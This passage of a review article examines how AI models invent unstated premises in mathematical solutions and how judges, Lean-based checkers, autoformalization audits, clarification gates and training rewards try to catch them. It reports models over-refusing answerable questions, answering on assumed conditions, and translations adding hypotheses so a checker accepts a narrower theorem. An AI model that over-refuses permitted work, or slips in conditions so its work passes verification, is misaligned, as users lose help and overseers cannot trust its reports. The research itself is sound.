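A judge's detection rate for assumption errors is the share of proofs with such errors that it rejects. The published counts cover only the proofs that the judge accepted, so they cannot give this rate. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted one proof with an assumption error, which would be 2% of such proofs if VerifierBench contained 50 and half of them if it contained two.

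A weaker judge's results show how uncertain the number is. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs, about 61% of those it examined, and only five of the 251 had assumption errors. If it missed assumption errors as often as other errors, VerifierBench contained only about eight proofs with assumption errors, and GPT-5.5-xhigh missed one in eight. But if assumption errors are unusually easy to detect, the same counts could mean there were many more.

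Some invented premises may also be classified as other kinds of error. Of the 112 proofs, 51 count as unjustified leaps and 11 as misread problems. As with the failures in ProverBench, either kind of error can involve a condition that the problem doesn't state.

### Eight checks instead of one

The verifier that graded the ProverBench proofs was trained from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. On a test set of 94 proofs, the original model rejected 51.6% of the invalid ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts raised this to 67.3%. A reward that also depended on the explanation raised it to 72.1%, which suggests that a verifier learns more when it has to find the actual error.

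After further training on expert labels and repaired proofs, the verifier rejected 77.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of the valid ones. Requiring a proof to pass all eight checks raised the rejection rate for invalid proofs to 85.0%, while the acceptance rate for valid ones fell only to 79.4%. These percentages are consistent with a split of 60 invalid and 34 valid proofs. If that was the split, the rule caught about five more invalid proofs and rejected less than one more valid proof on average.

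Both changes are much smaller than they would be if the checks were independent and equally reliable on every proof. A valid proof would then pass all eight checks with probability 0.814⁸, or about 19%, and almost no invalid proof would pass. The verifier evidently tends to repeat its verdict on the same proof. Repeated checks therefore help with errors that it detects only some of the time, but not with an invented premise that it accepts every time.

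Another option is to show the judge one step at a time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that models often write faulty inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation. To find invented premises, the judge would also need the list of givens. In the functional equation, the step from the formula ax² + bx + d to a = 1, b = 0 and d = 0 is valid, so the judge could tell that the formula has no source only by comparing it with the original problem.

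### What a formal proof exposes

A formal proof can be checked without relying on a judge's impression of the argument. In Lean, a theorem's statement lists its objects and hypotheses and then gives the conclusion. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof that follows. A proof that uses an earlier theorem has to establish each of that theorem's hypotheses, so Lean catches the kind of error that the premise audit missed, the use of a theorem outside its hypotheses.

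In a Lean version of the functional equation, P(x²) = P(x)² would be the only hypothesis about the polynomial P. A proof that writes P as ax² + bx + d would fail at that point, because nothing establishes that the degree is at most 2. The writer could add "P has degree 2" to the hypotheses, but every reader could then see it. Lean also lets a writer declare an axiom or put the placeholder "sorry" where a proof is missing, and a program can detect both.

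*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses such a program, called Comparator, to test AI systems on 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the problem's Lean statement. It rejects a submission if the theorem, or any definition it depends on, differs from this copy, so a submission that adds a convenient hypothesis to the theorem fails. It also rejects submissions that use any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

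A failed attempt at a formal proof is weaker evidence, because the model may have trouble with Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, includes a test set of 100 statements that aren't open problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5, proved 68 of them with access to Lean tools. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a correct argument may rely on standard results that Lean's mathematical library doesn't contain yet, so the model would have to prove those too.

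A formal proof may also follow a different route from the written solution. *Formal Conjectures* and Comparator deal with whether a theorem is true, but a reader checking a particular solution needs to know whether its own argument works. A system could formally prove that x² + 1 is the right answer to the remainder problem without assuming that P is quadratic, which would confirm the answer but leave the invented premise in the written solution undetected. To address this problem, *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) splits a written proof into segments and requires the formal proof to follow its structure. Following the structure is difficult because written proofs leave out steps that Lean requires, and the translator has to fill these gaps without changing the argument.

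### When the translation adds a condition

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, not the original problem. If a translator adds "P has degree 2" to the functional equation, Lean will accept the faulty solution as a correct proof of a narrower theorem.

In 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős Problem 124 to an AI system called Aristotle, which proved the Lean statement of the problem from *Formal Conjectures*. That statement included an extra hypothesis by mistake, but the proof didn't use it. Anyone can test whether a proof depends on a hypothesis by deleting the hypothesis and running the proof again. If Aristotle's proof had relied on the extra hypothesis, Lean would still have accepted the proof of the flawed statement, but the intended problem would have remained open.

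Nguyễn (2025) reported the result on the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem first needed to confirm the formal statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, confirmed that Aristotle had solved a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder version, which came from the original paper.

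Such differences were common in miniF2F, an older and widely used test of 488 competition problems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal statements differed in more than half of the problems. Some formal statements contained helpful extra assumptions. Others covered only nonnegative real numbers when the original problem covered all real numbers.

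Ospanov and colleagues also combined existing systems for translating problems and proving theorems. Earlier work had reported accuracies of about 97% for translation and 70% for proof, but together the systems solved only about 35% of the original problems. One reason is that language models had judged the translations. The automatic judge approved about 97% of the translations by a system called Herald, whereas human reviewers approved about 66%.

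A translator that never adds premises will also get some statements wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no values and therefore no maximum. A correct Lean statement has to add that the set is nonempty, which mathematicians usually take for granted. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, a leading system changed the meaning in some way in 19% of its translations.

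Some changes are hard to see because they come from Lean's definitions. In *Formal Conjectures*, an early definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required every coefficient to be odd. But Lean assigns each polynomial an infinite list of coefficients, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any statement about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. The corrected definition applies the requirement only to coefficients up to the degree.

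*Formal Conjectures* reports fixing 291 faulty statements. In 140 cases, the translator had misrepresented the source, for instance by omitting a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. Another 103 involved the behaviour of Lean's definitions, and 23 involved conventions that the source left unstated. A separate audit of the 100-statement test set found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three weakened the intended claim, so that a proof could count as a success while establishing too little.

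### How researchers check translations

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every new statement in *Formal Conjectures*. Contributors also prove simple facts about new definitions to check that they behave as expected. Trying to prove that x + 1 satisfies the definition of odd coefficients would have exposed the mistake. The maintainers also regularly have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. When they inspect the results, they mostly find faulty translations.

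An invented premise is also easier to find if the statement exists before anyone tries to solve the problem. OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under an outside force used the existing statement from *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to technical details such as imports and notation. A reader can compare the two versions and see that OpenAI didn't add a hypothesis to make the problem easier.

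Other researchers are trying to automate the comparison with the original text. Under the judging prompt in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, a model must match the conditions and conclusions one by one and label each as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. It must then look for missing or implicit conditions, and check even the conditions that play no part in reaching the conclusion.

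*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by linking individual phrases in the problem to expressions in the formal statement. Its test set, FaithAlign, contains 460 items with 4,982 such links. When a phrase is ambiguous, the item states which assumptions to use. An added hypothesis should then stand out because it matches no phrase in the problem and no stated assumption. A companion set of 146 items withholds the context and assumptions. Feng and colleagues found that links that depend on context are hard to recover.

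Checking a solution step by step also requires a translation that preserves the solution's mistakes. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests the translation of individual reasoning steps and requires faithfulness for invalid steps as well as valid ones. Suppose a solution to the three-values problem goes directly from the three values to "P(x) = x² + 1". If the translator adds "P has degree at most 2", the step becomes valid and Lean will accept it, although the original step does not follow from the givens.

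## What makes models invent fewer premises?

Users and developers can try to reduce invented premises before a model starts solving, while it talks with the user, during training, or after it has written a draft. Most tests of these remedies measure whether the final answer is right, but a model can get more answers right without inventing fewer premises.

### Auditing the premises first

*Audit-of-Understanding*, from October 2025, moves the check to the start. A first prompt tells the model to list the facts and assumptions that a solution needs, without solving the problem, and the method sorts them into given, inferred and missing. A second prompt tells the model to label each item "supported" or "missing" and justify the label using only what the question states or clearly implies. These labels override the earlier sorting. The model then answers from the supported items, citing them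 by number. On the three-values problem, a good list would include "P has degree at most 2". The audit would mark this as missing, so the model would give 10 only as a conditional answer.

The paper proves that a perfect audit reduces the probability of hallucination to zero, where hallucination means that the answer depends on a rejected premise. The proof is short because it assumes that the answer depends only on the question and the accepted premises. A language model may not satisfy this assumption, because the rejected items are still in its context when it writes its answer, and it can use premises that it never listed. For example, the audit can't reject the degree if the list leaves it out.

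For an imperfect audit, the paper puts an upper bound on the added risk of a wrong answer by adding the chances that the audit rejects supported premises and accepts unsupported ones. Suppose a solution needs three supported premises, and the model will also use an unsupported one if the audit accepts it. If the audit wrongly rejects each supported premise 5% of the time and accepts the unsupported one 20% of the time, the added risk is at most 3 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.35. A stricter audit accepts fewer unsupported premises but may reject more supported ones.

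The experiments tested three small models on GSM8K and two other collections of school problems, MultiArith and SVAMP. With the audit, Mistral-7B solved 48% of GSM8K, 64% of MultiArith and 74% of SVAMP, which was 4 to 8 percentage points better than with an ordinary chain of thought. The gains for Phi-3.5 Mini were marginal. The abstract reports gains of up to 45 points, but those are gains over self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from 20 attempts. For Mistral-7B on MultiArith, self-consistency must have scored only about 19%, far below a single ordinary attempt. Voting among attempts normally helps, so something probably went wrong with that baseline, and the gain of 4 to 8 points is the better estimate.

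Even that gain was measured as accuracy, on problems that nearly all have a definite answer. The researchers did not count invented premises or test the method on problems with a condition removed. The audit requires three prompts instead of one and relies on the same model that might invent the premise, so a model that assumes a quadratic while solving may assume it again while auditing. Extra instructions can also make results worse, as Madiraju's labelling prompt did with a small model.

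### A signal that something is missing

In a conversation, the model can ask the user for missing information. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a gate to determine when it should. A probe (a simple classifier) uses the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message to estimate the probability that necessary information is still missing. If the estimate is at least 0.5, a fixed prompt instructs the model to ask one question about the most important gap. Otherwise the model answers. The gate requires access to the model's activations but no further training of the model.

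In one test conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each, so she raises 54 × $2 = $108. Qwen3.5-9B received these facts one at a time. With only the number of trays given, the probe's estimate was 0.995, and the model asked how many muffins each tray held. After the reply, the estimate fell to 0.793, and the model asked about the price. The user answered that the muffins she does sell cost $2 each. The donation was still missing, but the estimate fell to 0.345, so the gate let the model answer. It answered 72 × $2 = $144. When the user mentioned the donation, the model corrected the answer to $108.

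The answer of $144 relies on the invented premise that Maria sells every muffin. Any threshold low enough to catch the gap would also have triggered a needless question after the user's last message. Nothing was missing by then, but the estimate was 0.403, higher than at the turn where the signal failed. The example is hard for people too, because without the donation it reads like a complete problem. Only the words about the muffins she "does" sell hint that she might keep some back.

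The full test has 423 conversations about school mathematics, small computer programs and descriptions of data. A simulated user answers the model's questions with facts from a script. The table compares the gate with two alternatives, no intervention and a recap that restates all the user's messages before the final answer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
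| Premature answers, no gate → gate | 98% → 43% | 99% → 62% | 94% → 23% | 92% → 69% |
| Correct at the end, no intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Correct at the end, gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Correct at the end, recap | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

Kamiński and colleagues call the outcome negative. The gate significantly improved the final result for two models and worsened it for Qwen3.5-9B, and it did not reliably beat the recap. The first row is more relevant to invented premises, though. The gate reduced premature answers by between a quarter and three quarters, but the final score doesn't reflect this reduction because the scripted user always goes on to supply the remaining facts. A real user who received $144 might have stopped there. A premature answer does not always involve an invented premise, because the model may have stated its assumption.

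It is also doubtful that the probe detects anything deeper than wording. At the same point in a conversation, a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did about as well. Probes trained on one collection of incomplete mathematical problems did work on another. Given a random complete problem and a random incomplete one, they ranked the pair correctly 77% to 97% of the time. But probes trained on single questions failed in conversations, so the researchers had to train new ones.

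### Asking for the right item

The gate added about half to one user message per conversation. In 62% to 77% of the gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that the script could not answer, so deciding to ask is evidently easier for models than knowing what to ask.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with problems that lack up to four necessary conditions. For example, the first message of the muffin problem leaves out three: the size of a tray, the price and the donation. On logic problems, models classified an incomplete problem as complete only 0.6% of the time. However, they chose the number of missing conditions from 0 to 4 or "not sure", and these options already suggest that something may be missing. When two conditions were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated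 it. A model that underestimates it stops asking too soon, as in the muffin conversation.

Choosing which conditions to ask about was even harder. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the logic problems with two missing conditions, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many to pick helped only a little. When the researchers supplied the missing values, the models solved the problems, so the difficulty was in working out what to ask. School mathematics was much easier. Recent models solved nearly all of the original version, so Huang and colleagues wrote a harder one. But even on the original version, models that could ask only one question at a time often stopped early and guessed.

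A bad first question did little harm if the next one was good. For 12 of 14 models, the share of such conversations that ended with enough information was within five percentage points of the share for those with a good first question. Kamiński and colleagues' results also suggest that persistence helps. For every model, their most successful gate kept asking until the script ran out, although it can't work outside the experiment because it requires the script's length.

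### Rewards for individual steps

Outcome rewards depend only on a model's final answer. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, from July 2026, adds a reward for individual steps. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. For each step in an attempt, it judges whether each of the other attempts supports the step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). A judgement has a weight of 0.8 if the other attempt reached the right answer and 0.2 if it did not. Training then reinforces steps that are more consistent with the other attempts more strongly when the attempt succeeded, and penalizes them less when it failed. The adjustment is at most 20% in either direction.

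The gains in accuracy were small. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 85.4% of MATH-500 after training with the step reward, compared with 84.8% after ordinary outcome-based training. A breakdown of its attempts by type of error, before and after training with the step reward, is more useful here.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.3% | 72.2% |
| Wrong about a fact the model knows | 22.8% | 16.9% |
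| Wrong about a fact the model does not know | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.1% | 7.7% |

Almost all of the improvement is in factual errors. Conflicts with the context, such as using a length that differs from the one in the problem, increased, and these are the closest category to invented premises. If the researchers again used 2,500 problems, as in their original analysis, the increase is about 14 cases and could easily be chance. The table also compares the trained model only with the untrained one, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced part of the drop in factual errors.

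This reward may not help with premises, because it favours whatever the attempts agree on. Suppose the answer key for the three-values problem gives 10. Six attempts assume a quadratic and answer 10, while two object that the degree is missing. In each of the six, the assumption matches five other successful attempts and conflicts with two failed ones, so it scores 5 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 3.6. The objection matches one other failed attempt and conflicts with six successful ones, so it scores 0.2 − 6 × 0.8 = −4.6. Consistency rewards should work better against occasional slips, such as a false edge that appears in only one of eight attempts.

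Li and Ng's step reward relies on outside knowledge instead. In the same comparison, their method gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a higher score on the factual test HaluEval, 73.4% against 71.1%. But outside knowledge does not include the givens of a particular problem. Training on unanswerable problems, especially with a reward for identifying the missing information, addresses invented premises more directly.

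The consistency method also makes each training step 43% to 46% slower, and its judgements are imperfect. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct judged that two attempts contradicted each other, GPT-4.1 agreed only 76% of the time.

### Checking and revising a draft

Systems for research mathematics often combine a model that writes proofs with a verifier that returns objections. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which several reviewers independently read the complete proof alongside the original problem. They look for results used under the wrong assumptions and for claims that earlier reviews had accepted only conditionally. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if other reviewers approve it. The system then revises the proof or tries another approach. The verifier in *Colombo* (2026) also checks refutations, because a counterexample disproves a claim only if it satisfies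 the claim's assumptions.

When a verifier objects to an invented premise, the writer can prove it, find an argument that doesn't need it, or add it to the statement. For the functional equation, adding it changes the statement to "x² is the only quadratic solution", which is true but doesn't answer the question. The verifier therefore needs the original problem as well as the latest draft. In one of the review prompts from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a claim that requires additional hypotheses counts as a sign that the proof is incorrect. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instructs the reviewer to look for hidden assumptions and not to repair substantive gaps silently.

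Sometimes the statement does need another hypothesis. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes translating a 2003 theorem by Moudafi and Oliny into a formal proof. Their proof invokes a condition "by hypothesis", but the theorem doesn't list it. The translation adds this condition and the assumption that a solution exists, both of which the original proof uses. *Paper2Lean* distinguishes this from adding an unsupported restriction just to complete a proof.

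Good records make such repairs easier to follow. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) includes a format that justifies every step and shows how long each temporary assumption remains in force. Its example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, in which step 1 assumes that there are finitely many and step 16 discharges that assumption. If a proof never discharged an assumption, a reader would be able to see that in the record.

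Revision also takes time when the objection is mistaken. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the verifier examines a rewritten version of the proof, and a second check then compares each reported error with the original. This check can dismiss a reported error only by quoting the original passage that contains the reasoning said to be missing.

There is little direct evidence that these loops remove invented premises, because a higher score can have other causes. If only a fifth of the drafts are valid, the error rates from *AdvancedMathBench* imply that about 42% of the drafts GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts are valid. A system that keeps writing independent drafts until this verifier accepts one would therefore about double its success rate, writing 2.7 drafts on average. But most accepted proofs would still be wrong, with errors that this verifier tends to miss. A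 loop that responds to specific objections may do better.

The second batch of First Proof offers a hint that revision can help, since the two systems that ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's underlying model inside a larger program sometimes reported what they had not proved. But revision was not the only difference between these systems and the model on its own, and the evidence comes from only a few proofs.

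### Refusing, asking or answering conditionally

A remedy that makes a model more cautious can also make it refuse problems it could solve. Kamiński and colleagues also tested their gate on single questions, where it replaced the answer with a refusal. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B refused 86% of the unanswerable questions but also 64% of the answerable ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered these figures to 78% and 48%. At every threshold they tried, the gate did worse overall than a one-line prompt inviting the model to abstain. The questions covered mathematics and other subjects, and refusal rates differed greatly between subjects. For Qwen3.5-9B and Granite-4.1-8B, the gate refused 94% to 99% of the mathematical problems, although half of them were complete.

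A conditional answer can avoid both errors. When the donation was still missing from the muffin problem, the model could have replied that Maria raises $144 if she sells all 72 muffins. To allow for her keeping back some fraction d, it could have given the formula $144 × (1 − d), which equals $108 when d is a quarter. This works best when the user can easily tell whether the condition holds and a few cases or a short formula cover the possibilities. Asking the user is better when each possibility needs its own long solution and the user is there to reply. If neither is practical, the model can decline to answer and name the missing condition.

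Outside mathematics, stating an assumption has not reliably prevented a loss of quality. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed details from questions given to three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The agents usually did not notice that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, the reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than those where the agent had noticed nothing.

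This does not mean that stating the assumption made the reports worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed the gap mainly when the question was especially unclear. The scores also measured how well each report answered the complete question, so warning the reader did not raise a report's score. But a stated assumption is easy to correct only if the work that depends on it is easy to redo. A user can correct $144 to $108 in a moment, whereas a long report about the wrong population or period has to be rewritten.

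### What developers measure

In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model uses context to fill routine gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI also reports a rate of 4.2% on its internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this figure does not separate invented premises from false facts. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who criticized the model's system card, the document that describes its testing, for not always properly explaining the evaluations.

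Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has separate sections on factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations. In an input hallucination, the model misrepresents what it has received. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, describes a test with 500 prompts that require tools the model doesn't have and 500 that refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. It gives a non-hallucination rate of 84.8% for Mythos Preview. The prompts with missing attachments resemble mathematical problems with a missing condition, since the model has to notice that its input is incomplete. They are probably easier, because the prompt mentions the missing attachment, while the three-values problem never mentions a degree.

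Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but that its replies were slightly more often excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Neither finding shows how often the model invents a condition when one is missing or how often it declines a complete problem, which are the two rates that matter most for this trade-off.
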